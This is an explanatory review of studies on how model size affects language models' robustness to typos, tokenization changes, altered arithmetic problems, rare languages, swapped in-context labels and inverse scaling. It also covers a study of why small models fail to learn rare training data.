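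Newer small models show a similar benefit of size. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested how often small models that make quick decisions changed their answers when 20% of the characters had typos. Tev1-0.8B changed 16.0% of its answers and Tev1-4B changed 8.0%. Nimble-9B, which is larger but may have been trained differently, changed 6.0%. The reply format also made a difference. Qwen3.5 4B changed 10.7% of its answers when it replied with a single token and 14.9% when it replied in JSON, a structured data format.

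The task mattered even more. Tev1-0.8B changed up to 28% of its answers on HANS, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but no more than 3% on descriptions of patients who needed triage. The patient descriptions contained redundant clues, so enough information remained despite the typos.

Search models follow the same pattern. They turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and match each query to the documents whose numbers are closest. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis et al., 2026) compared three sizes of Qwen3's search model. On a set of real search questions, misspellings reduced result quality by 17.4% at 0.6 billion parameters and by 10.1% at 8 billion. Size helped less, and less consistently, on queries that were reordered or paraphrased.

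Some studies find no clear benefit from larger size. *LANTERN* (2026) reports no clear correlation between size and robustness across several tests, and on one of them Llama 3.2 1B did slightly better with noise than without. With CodeGen, an older family of code models, whether the larger model is more robust depends on the measure. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that the 16B model solved more problems than the 2B model in the worst case (21.7% against 17.4%), but its relative drop was larger (35.9% against 27.9%).

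### The same text split into different tokens

A typo also changes how a model's tokenizer splits the text. The tokenizer normally splits a given string in one fixed way, but many other splits into valid tokens would spell the same words. A model can receive unfamiliar splits after developers trim or replace its tokenizer. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested random splits in up to 27 languages. This isolates the effect of tokenization because the letters stay the same.

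On MLQA, which tests answering questions from a passage, Qwen3 4B lost 14.7% of its clean score, 8B lost 12.0% and 14B lost 10.8%. The clean scores were 47.6, 58.1 and 65.3, so each model lost about 7 points. As with Gemma and typos, the larger models had smaller relative drops because their clean scores were higher.

The arithmetic results are better evidence that size itself helps. On MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, the three models had nearly equal clean scores of 44 to 46, but their relative drops were 21.1%, 19.9% and 16.2%. Clean accuracy can't explain why the 4B model lost 9.3 points and the 14B model only 7.3.

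The multiple-choice results for Qwen3 4B are unusable because it often did not follow the instructions and its score rose when the tokens changed. Differences between model families were also larger than those between the Qwen3 sizes. Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of its score on average over six tests, while Qwen3 8B lost 11.4%.

### Style, grammar and negation

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on about 100 GSM8K problems for each type of change. GPT-4o wrote the changes and the researchers checked them. The table shows the percentage of problems on which a model's result changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so it does not measure loss of accuracy.

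| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Capitalization | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Active to passive voice | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Singaporean English | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |

The 70B model was clearly steadier than the 8B model under most surface changes, but the 405B model was no steadier than the 70B. With 100 problems per change, a gap of three or four points between the two larger models could easily be chance.

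Negation is different because adding "not" to a condition can change a problem's right answer. Otmakhova and colleagues updated the answers where necessary. A model that still gives the old answer has missed the change, perhaps because it remembers the original problem. The gap between 22% and 17% is within sampling error, so these results don't show that size helps with negation. They also provide little evidence about brittleness to wording, because a model should change its answer when the question changes.

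### Mistakes in earlier reasoning

An error can also enter halfway through a solution, for example when one program passes its partial work to another. Aravindan and Kejriwal (*Fragile Thoughts*, 2026) gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to GSM8K problems and asked them to finish. In one problem, a boy has 14 buttons and receives 42 more, but the altered solution gave the sum as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini continued from 54 and got the wrong answer. In a similar problem, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the mistake and recalculated.

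They changed 100 solutions in each of five ways. For the three Mistral models in their test, the benefit of size depended on the type of error. The table gives the points lost compared with an unaltered partial solution, so a negative number is a gain.

| Change to the partial solution | Ministral 3B | Ministral 8B | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 58 | 29 | 8 |
| Different unit | 33 | 6 | 1 |
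| Missing steps | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Irrelevant extra details | 6 | −3 | 1 |

The clearest evidence that size helps comes from adding wrong calculations to a partial solution, which lowered Ministral 8B's accuracy by 29 points and Mistral Large's by 8. The models scored 98% and 97%, respectively, when the partial solution was correct, so their starting accuracy doesn't explain the gap. However, they differ in more than size, because Mistral Large activates only 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters at a time.

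The unit results are less reliable because many questions don't say which unit the answer should use. A model that answered in seconds instead of hours may not have made a mistake. Irrelevant details did little harm to any model except the smallest, so there was almost no room for further increases in size to help.

Aravindan and Kejriwal also fitted a line through all 13 models for each type of error. On these lines, a model ten times larger kept about 19 percentage points more of its clean accuracy after a wrong calculation, 6.5 more after a change of unit and less than 1 more after irrelevant details. The exact slopes deserve little weight because the researchers had to guess the sizes of the commercial models.

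### Which changes size protects against

Size seems to help most when the input still contains the information a model needs to correct the error. The words around a typo usually reveal the intended word, and a capable model can redo a wrong sum. The strongest evidence is for wrong calculations, where the gains from size were large even between models with equal scores on unaltered inputs. The gains are smaller for typos and unusual tokenization, and much of the apparent benefit there reflects larger models' higher scores on unaltered inputs.

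Larger models are not reliably better at handling odd formatting. Llama 3.1 70B handled padding better than the 8B model, but Qwen3 8B did worse than Qwen3 4B. A developer would learn more from testing the exact prompt format than from the parameter count. Paraphrasing lowered the downloadable models' scores in Brittlebench by about a point or less at every size, perhaps because GPT-4o's rewording made some questions easier. Substituting synonyms can lower scores more, but in Kostić and colleagues' MMLU results the losses mostly tracked the models' scores on the unaltered questions.

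So far, larger models do better on questions with typos mostly because they are more capable in general. Qwen3 32B beats Qwen3 8B by 3.0 points on clean questions and by 4.0 points when half the words are likely to contain a typo. The large models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

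## Do smaller models lose more when the problem itself is new?

Smaller models do not reliably lose more accuracy than larger ones when a familiar kind of problem comes with new names and numbers. Larger models have a clearer advantage when the new problem needs extra steps or is in a language rare in their training data. When a problem contains a misleading detail or breaks a familiar rule, larger models sometimes lose more. Much of the evidence comes from school arithmetic, because researchers can easily write new problems and check the answers.

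### Newly written problems

A model that has partly memorized GSM8K's public test problems will score lower on new problems of equal difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured this loss with GSM1k, 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from a language model. In one problem, Marge works 30 hours a week at $15 an hour, and the model must find how many weeks she needs to work to buy a $3,600 car.

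The comparison works only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. A second group of people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. They also matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K. People trying to pick one new problem out from four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In a 15-minute test, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

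The table shows how many points the smallest and largest models tested in each of five families lost from GSM8K to GSM1k. A negative number is a gain. The standard prompt contained five worked examples from GSM8K's training set. The alternative prompt used eight examples from elsewhere and a slightly different answer format.

| Family | Sizes | Smaller, standard | Larger, standard | Smaller, alternative | Larger, alternative |
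|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | 5.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | −3.4 |
| Yi Chat | 6B, 34B | 8.0 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Gemma | 2B, 7B | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| CodeLlama | 7B, 70B | −0.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Phi-3 (long-context version) | 3.8B, 14B | 1.1 | 4.4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

In the Llama 3 and Yi families, the smaller model lost more with both prompts, which fits the usual claim. With the standard prompt, Llama 3 8B kept 81% of its odds of a right answer and the 70B model kept 93%, so the larger model's higher clean score does not explain its smaller loss. The 4.3-point gap between their losses could still be due to chance, because its standard error is about 2.5 points if the two models' errors are independent.

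The other three families don't support the claim. Gemma 7B lost more points than Gemma 2B, although both lost about 8% of their GSM8K score. CodeLlama 7B solved only one GSM8K problem in eight, so its score had little room to fall. In Phi-3, the larger model lost more with one prompt and less with the other.

Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to lose more accuracy on new problems, which suggests that some had partly memorized the test. The strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the explanation that a sufficiently capable model learns the method even if it has also seen the answers. Another possibility is that the developers of these models were more careful to keep test problems out of the training data. But Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a loss, and the company is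 unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

The size of the loss is a poor measure of how well a model solves new problems. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, lost 6.3 points but solved 50.4% of GSM1k. Llama 2 70B, about 26 times as large, lost 0.8 points and solved 54.4%.

### New names and numbers in old problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 5,000 new versions of 100 GSM8K problems. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between sets of 100 versions. Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst.

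Larger models did not consistently lose less. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models lost 5.9 points at 2 billion parameters, 7.9 at 9 billion and 3.7 at 27 billion. The smallest Phi-3 model lost 4.3 points and the largest lost 6.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points.

Some of the published scores look like copying errors. Base and instruction-tuned Gemma 7B are both listed at 25.6% on the new versions, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. When Długosz and colleagues retested the base model, it scored 47.7% on the new versions, and its drop from the originals shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3.

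Długosz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 of the 25 models to find out which losses could be due to chance. The 50 versions of each problem are not independent, and there are only 100 original problems to compare them with. The researchers used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that gives each template its own level of difficulty and then estimates a single effect of being a new version:

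$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = a + u_i + bv.$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of a right answer, $a$ is its general level, $u_i$ is the easiness of template $i$, and $v$ is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version. If $b$ is negative, the model does worse on new versions than on originals from the same templates. To see how much $b$ could vary by chance, the researchers drew 2,000 random samples from the 100 templates and re-estimated it on each one.

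Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average loss across all 20 was 5.3 points. Only eight of the losses were statistically significant (p < 0.05). The table lists these by size, and its last column adjusts for the larger numbers in the new versions.

| Model | Parameters | Original | New versions | Points lost | p-value | p-value allowing for larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
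| Gemma 2B | 2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7B | 60.0 | 39.7 | 20.3 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 87.0 | 79.4 | 7.6 | 0.013 | 0.239 |
| Gemma 7B (instruction-tuned) | 7B | 31.0 | 22.8 | 8.2 | 0.043 | 0.133 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 (instruction-tuned) | 7B | 36.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 | 0.025 | 0.207 |
| Mathstral 7B | 7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 6.9 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 7.6 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
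| Gemma 2 9B | 9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | 7.9 | 0.024 | 0.013 |

Four of the eight losses are no longer statistically significant after the adjustment for larger numbers. Larger numbers account for part of each of these four losses, and the rest is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though it may still be real. Before the adjustment, the new versions multiplied Gemma 2B's odds of a right answer by 0.42, and afterwards by 0.49. For Phi-3.5-mini, the figure rose from 0.33 to 0.59.

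After a correction for testing 20 models at once, only Phi-2's loss remained significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the losses they reported would not be significant under a test that treats both the old and new problems as samples, but they doubt that such tests add much to their argument.

Phi-2's main weakness seems to have been arithmetic. When the prompt asked for a short Python program and a computer ran it, Phi-2 scored 63.0% on the original problems and 66.6% on the new versions. When it worked in ordinary text, it sometimes got stuck. On a problem about a six-hour car rental, for example, it kept doubling the hourly price past the fortieth hour.

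Larger numbers did not explain the losses of Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B. But those losses shrank and were no longer significant when Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples in the prompt. They suggest that these two models relied on patterns learned from GSM8K-style text. The two models most likely to have this problem were among the larger of the eight.

The re-analysis cannot show whether size helps. Losses were significant for three of the seven models below 4 billion parameters, five of the 11 with 7 to 9 billion, and neither of the two larger ones. If size made no difference, there would be about a one-in-three chance that neither larger model would be among the eight with significant losses. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than many models that run in data centers. The test could also easily miss a real loss, because it had only 100 original problems.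 For Gemma 2 27B, the 95% interval runs from an 86% fall in the odds of a right answer to an 81% rise.

### Extra steps and misleading details

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the model has to find the price of a 60-minute call. The longer version adds a further price cut after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills above $10, which changes the answer from $31 to $18.

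Another test added a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is still 190. Both Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The table shows the percentage of problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models and two OpenAI models solved.

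| Model | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Misleading detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.1 | 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Size helped a great deal with the longer problems, where Gemma 2 2B kept only 11% of its score and the 27B model kept 72%. This is partly because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve about 66% of four-step problems and 53% of six-step problems. With 98% accuracy per step, the figures are 92% and 89%. In this example, each model's accuracy per step stays the same as the problems get longer, so a loss like this mostly reflects a harder test.

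Accumulating errors may not be the whole explanation. If every step were equally hard, each extra clause would reduce a model's score by about the same proportion. In all three Gemma models, the second clause reduced the score by a larger proportion than the first. The second clause may be harder, since it often involves a condition such as the discount.

The misleading details reversed the pattern, hurting the larger model more. Gemma 2 2B lost 24 points and the 27B model lost 58. The small model's odds of a right answer fell to 28% of their original value, and the 27B model's fell to 6%. The larger model still solved more of these problems, but by a much smaller margin.

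Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute such errors to learned habits. Most school problems use every number they give, so a model that has learned this pattern will try to use the number of small kiwis too. Some of the added details are also ambiguous. One problem asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful person might leave out the donated items.

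Other irrelevant details do much less harm. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment, irrelevant details in a partial solution barely reduced most models' performance. Models seem to be affected more by how tempting an irrelevant detail is than by whether one is present.

### The same problems in other languages

*MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to nine languages. English, Chinese, French and Japanese have plenty of text for training, while Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi have much less. The researchers made templates from 248 problems and created five new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. In some tests they also added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about an uncle who brings Janet 41 apples every week.

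The next table compares scores on the original problems with scores after all three changes, averaged over the nine languages. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Original | Changed | Points lost | Share of original odds kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.9 | 32.1 | 16.8 | 49% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.3 | 49.4 | 16.9 | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.6 | 54.6 | 17.0 | 48% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67.0 | 52.3 | 14.7 | 54% |
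| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.1 | 70.4 | 8.7 | 63% |

Xu and colleagues report that losses grow with size in Gemma 3 and shrink with size in GPT-OSS. Their averages support the second finding but barely support the first. The three Gemma models lost almost the same number of points, and each model's odds of a correct answer fell by about half. As a share of the original score, the loss fell with size, from 34% for the 4B model to 24% for the 27B model.

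Models with similar scores on the original problems can lose very different amounts when the problems change. In the four languages with plenty of training text, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 32B all averaged about 89% on the original problems, but lost 18.6, 10.5 and 4.7 points respectively on the changed ones. Their sizes are too similar to explain this, so differences in training or in how they answer must matter. For example, GPT-OSS always reasons before answering, while the researchers turned off Qwen3's optional reasoning mode.

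Changing the numbers caused most of the drop in accuracy, as in GSM-Symbolic, and harder arithmetic again seems to be an important cause. On English problems with only the numbers changed, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 96.8% to 83.1%. GPT-5.4 classified the errors and labelled 14.8% of the answers as containing arithmetic mistakes. Such mistakes must have been few on the original problems, since only 3.2% of the final answers were wrong.

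The original problems give stronger evidence that size helps with an unfamiliar language. GPT-OSS 20B and 120B scored 89% and 92% in the four languages with plenty of text, a gap of less than 3 points. In the other five they scored 49% and 69%, a gap of about 20 points. The arithmetic was the same in every language, and the two models belong to the same release.

The smaller model may know less Igbo or Twi, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean it is more brittle. But the result agrees with Calderon and colleagues' finding that larger fine-tuned models generally lost less performance in a new domain.

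### New rules in the prompt

A user may also change the rules of a task. For example, a company might label a message "negative" when it needs no reply, even if the message is friendly. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models would follow unfamiliar labels shown in the prompt.

In one experiment, the prompt contained 16 examples from each of two classes with the labels swapped, so that positive film reviews were labeled "negative" and negative ones "positive". The researchers still scored the answers by the usual labels. A model would therefore keep its normal accuracy if it ignored the examples and fall below 50% if it followed them.

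The average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 across several tasks fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. Smaller models' accuracy changed much less and rarely fell below 50%. Google's PaLM models showed the same pattern, and they are especially useful for this comparison because the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data.

Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can override what they learned in training, but their definition of "large" is partly circular. They counted the biggest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, as small because it behaved like the small ones, falling only to the level of guessing. Training also matters, since instruction-tuned versions of PaLM did not fall below that level at any size.

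In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so a model could learn the rule only from the examples. Smaller models again lost more. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM 8B and 62B did no better than guessing, while the 540B model did much better. Instruction tuning raised the 8B model's average score by 9.6 points, almost to the level of the 62B model without it.

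Following swapped labels is useful only if the user meant to swap them. If the labels are mistakes, the larger model copies them, and a developer would see a loss of 68 points. The smaller model would look more robust because it ignored the examples.

### When larger models do worse

Inverse scaling is a pattern in which larger models do worse than smaller ones on a task. A well-known example uses the Python line `len, print = print, len`, which swaps the names of two standard functions so that `print` measures length and `len` displays text.

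In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) placed lines that swap two function names before ordinary Python functions. They compared the probability each model assigned to a correct continuation, which used the swapped names, with the probability it assigned to an incorrect one, which used the usual names. The models assigned higher probability to the incorrect continuation, and in some families this bias grew stronger with model size.

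In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) used a public contest to collect 11 tasks on which larger models do worse. One task redefines familiar symbols, for example by setting π to 462 and asking for its first digit. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters and found that performance still fell with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six others, it fell at first and then rose.

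A likely explanation is that size strengthens two competing tendencies. A larger model has stronger habits, such as beginning π with a 3, but it also makes better use of instructions in the prompt. Suppose $h$ is the strength of the habit and $e$ is the weight the model gives to the new rule, both measured in log-odds. The chance that it follows the new rule is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,h-e}},$$

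where the base of the power is the usual constant 2.718. For illustration, a small model with $h = 1$ and $e = 0.5$ would follow the rule 38% of the time. A medium-sized model with $h = 3$ and $e = 1.5$ would follow it only 18% of the time, because its habit has grown faster than its attention to the rule. With $h = 4$ and $e = 6$, a still larger model would follow it 88% of the time.

Better prompts can reduce these losses but don't always eliminate them. Wei, Kim and colleagues found that a worked example or step-by-step reasoning helped on some of the contest tasks. In MGSM-Pro, new numbers and an irrelevant sentence lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score by 14.0 points without worked examples and by 9.6 points with eight.

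Examples helped less against the misleading details in Mirzadeh and colleagues' test. The researchers gave models eight worked versions of the same problem without the misleading detail, which should have shown that the detail was unnecessary. Several models improved little or not at all, though some weaker ones improved a lot. Examples that did contain misleading details made no difference to Llama 3 8B and slightly lowered Phi-3's score.

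### Which kinds of novelty favor larger models

Size helps most when a new problem requires more knowledge or more correct steps in a row. The evidence is strongest for languages with little training text and for longer arithmetic problems, although performance on both partly reflects general ability. Larger models are also better at learning an unfamiliar rule from examples, but instruction tuning can give a small model much of the same benefit.

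When only the names and numbers in a problem change, larger models do not consistently lose less performance than smaller ones. The results vary between model families and prompts, and part of the loss occurs because the new numbers are larger. For a developer who expects familiar problems with new details, model family may matter more than size.

Large models are most at risk when the right answer goes against a strong habit. A larger model may still get more of these problems right, as Gemma 2 27B did with the misleading details, but its score on ordinary problems will greatly overstate how well it does on them. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may have weaker habits or better ways of checking them. In MGSM-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 15.3 points after all three changes, while the newer Gemini 3.0 Flash lost 6.9.

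## Why would a smaller model cope worse with what was rare in its training data?

A small model may never properly learn the rare parts of its training data, because more common material takes up the parameters needed to learn them. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose this explanation in *Why Larger Models Learn More* and test it in simple networks and in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The explanation fits some results on new problems. For example, GPT-OSS 20B nearly matched GPT-OSS 120B on school arithmetic in languages with plenty of training text, but trailed it by about 20 points in five languages with little.

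In this research, *loss* means a model's prediction error, which training reduces. It does not mean a fall in a test score.

### What more data cannot fix

A small model might do badly on rare material only because it has had too little training. Huang and colleagues argue that more training would not always help. They start from a scaling law, a formula that researchers have fitted to the results of many training runs:

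$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $L_0$ the loss that no model can avoid. The other letters are fitted constants. With unlimited data the last term disappears but the middle term stays, so a model of a given size can't reduce its loss below a certain level.

A larger model can get below that floor with a limited amount of data. If its developer divides the computing budget between parameters and data in the best way, the formula implies that the data term is $\alpha/\beta$ times the size term. The larger model's loss is then below the smaller model's floor whenever

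$$\frac{N_{\text{large}}}{N_{\text{small}}} > \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

This ratio is about 4 with the exponents that Huang and colleagues use, 0.46 and 0.51, but it would be about 10 with 0.34 and 0.28. In either case, no amount of training text would let a model with 1 billion parameters match a well-trained model with 20 billion.

That conclusion depends on the formula holding far beyond the training runs it was based on, and Huang and colleagues accept that it may not. The formula also covers only average loss, so it can't show which part of the data the small model is unable to learn.

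### Which features a small model learns

Huang and colleagues trained simple networks on a mixture of up to 32 tasks. Each task was to predict some numbers from an input of 1,024 random values. The right answer depended on several features of the input, some stronger than others. The network first compressed each input into $N$ numbers, where $N$ is its width, and then used them to answer. All the tasks shared these $N$ numbers, so a narrow network could not keep every feature.

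The value of keeping a feature is its utility:

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of training examples that come from task $k$, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the strength of that task's feature $j$. Leaving out a feature adds exactly its utility to the average loss. Huang and colleagues prove that the best network of width $N$ therefore keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to.

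This example is invented and does not come from their paper. Suppose task A makes up 95% of training and task B 5%, and each task has five features, with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The utilities of A's features are then about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038. B's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05, so it ranks fifth overall, behind four of A's features.

The table shows what networks of four widths keep and their loss on both the training mix and a new mix that is half A and half B.

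| Width | Features of A | Features of B | Loss on training mix | Loss on half-and-half mix | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.171 | 0.783 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.752 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.061 | 0.252 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.21 |

The network of width 3 has learned nothing about B. As with test scores, the choice of measure affects how much more brittle it looks than the network of width 5. When B becomes common, the loss rises by 0.61 at width 3 and 0.19 at width 5, which is a large difference. The proportional increases are much closer, with the loss becoming 4.6 times as high at width 3 and 4.1 times as high at width 5.

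In this example, a wider network always does better on the new mix, but it becomes less sensitive to the shift only when it learns more of B. At width 4, the additional place goes to A's fourth feature, which lowers the loss on both mixes but lowers it more on the training mix, so the gap between the two losses grows. The same happens at width 6.

The narrow network can learn B. If it trained on B alone, it would keep three of B's features, and retraining it on the half-and-half mix would also change what it keeps. Huang and colleagues likewise used tasks that each network could learn separately, so the rare tasks lose out because they compete with common ones.

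The trained networks closely matched the predicted ranking. After 100,000 training steps, each network had learned the tasks whose utility was high enough for its width. Networks of six widths were trained further, to 1 million steps, and on the tasks that did not fit, they still did about as badly as if they had always guessed the average.

The ranking depends on a task's complexity as well as its frequency. If a task's strength is spread over many features, each one has low utility, so the network may leave some of them out even if the task is fairly common. When Huang and colleagues varied this complexity, networks sometimes learned a feature of a rarer task before the weaker features of a more common one.

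### How common tasks erase rare ones

The ranking describes the result of training. Huang and colleagues also explain how a network reaches that result through interference, in which updates from common tasks overwrite what the network learned from a rare one.

The simplest example is a network with a single neuron and two tasks. The neuron is like an arrow that solves the common task when it points in one direction and the rare task when it points at a right angle to that. If the arrow lies close to the common direction, each update from the common task reduces the remaining angle by a fraction of about $2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of each training step. After $G$ such updates, about $(1-2\eta)^G$ of the original angle is left. With a learning rate of 0.01, the neuron keeps about 67% of what it learned from a rare example after 20 common updates, and about 2% after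 200. Training on the next rare example then starts almost from nothing. With two neurons, each can learn a different task, so the network can retain what it learned about the rare one.

In wider networks, the updates from common tasks also become weaker. Training changes a network only where it still makes errors, and Huang and colleagues prove that the square root of the remaining error on the common tasks limits the size of their updates. A narrow network never reduces that error very far, so common examples keep changing all its neurons. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks well, they change its neurons much less, and what it learns about the rare task can build up.

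A network learns a rare feature if its utility is higher than that of the weakest common feature it would replace. In the example with tasks A and B, B's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05, which is lower than that of A's fourth feature (0.059) but higher than that of A's fifth (0.038). A network therefore learns nothing about B until its width reaches 5.

To isolate forgetting, Huang and colleagues varied the gaps between examples of the rare task while keeping its overall frequency the same. They withheld the task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied the missing examples in one batch. A narrow network learned a little of the task from each batch and lost it before the next, while a wide network kept most of it and improved each time. Longer gaps hurt every network, but narrow ones far more.

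### The test in language models

Simple networks may behave differently from language models, so Huang and colleagues also pretrained models with the OLMo design at nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, a public text collection, and inserted examples of two invented tasks at controlled frequencies.

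Each example had three tokens. The first two came from a set of 100 random tokens, each assigned a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the third token showed whether the first number was smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", for instance, "pony" meant that it was. In the addition task, the third token was the one whose number equaled the sum of the first two numbers, wrapping around to 0 after 99.

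The hidden numbers were arbitrary, so ordinary text could not have taught the models these tasks. The researchers also kept half of the 10,000 possible pairs out of training and used them for testing, so a model could do well on those pairs only by working out the hidden numbers' structure.

The frequencies ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch of training text to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at frequencies where smaller ones failed. In the addition task, only larger models that saw examples fairly often moved from memorizing the training pairs to solving new ones.

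When each batch contained about 10 to 100 comparison examples, models of every size had about the same task loss once they reached the same loss on general text, though larger models got there with less training. With only one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another, while the larger models continued to improve.

Huang and colleagues then repeated the test of gaps, giving each model the same total number of comparison examples. Some models saw one example in every batch, others saw 10 every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones left the models with a higher loss, so the total number of examples was not all that mattered. When models of different sizes saw 100 examples every 100 batches, the larger ones also retained more of the task from one set of examples to the next.

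In a model that had learned the comparison task, the researchers found a single direction in its internal activity that represented the hidden order of the tokens. Shifting the activity along that direction changed the model's answer as predicted in 96% of cases. This feature developed faster in larger models and in models that saw the task more often. The researchers found the same trend in the addition task, where they looked for wave-like patterns that networks are known to use for such sums.

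The most direct test of interference used gradients, the directions in which training would change the parameters to reduce the loss on some examples. Huang and colleagues compared the gradient from ordinary text with the gradient for the comparison task, in the neurons most involved in that task. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles, so training on one doesn't affect the other. The average similarity was almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

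Ordinary text therefore moved the neurons that the smaller model needed for the task, while it barely affected those in the larger model. But the average was positive, so ordinary text, if anything, pushed slightly toward the task. These figures are better evidence of frequent collisions than of steady erasure. Two random directions are also closer to a right angle in a larger space, so a bigger model would tend to score lower even before training. That extra room is part of the proposed mechanism, but it makes the comparison less striking.

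Huang and colleagues did not test models with very long training, which is the main gap in the evidence. Companies often train the small models they release on far more text. Liquid AI's models of about 1 billion parameters, for example, trained on over 130 times as many tokens as the largest run in that study. The plateaus in the smaller OLMo models and the million-step runs in the simple networks suggest that longer training would not solve the problem, but neither is a direct test.

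### From rare tasks to brittleness

Huang and colleagues studied which tasks a model fails to learn, but did not measure how its performance changes when the inputs shift. A small model that never learned Twi gets no worse at Twi when its developer launches it in Ghana, but its average score falls because more of the questions are in Twi.

On this account, a small model's performance should therefore drop more than a large one's only when the new setting contains more of the material that the small model failed to learn. A different mix of common requests should not put the small model at a special disadvantage. The arithmetic results fit this reasonably well, since size helped much more with rare languages than with new names and numbers. This is only a rough check, because the researchers did not know how often each kind of problem appeared in the training data.

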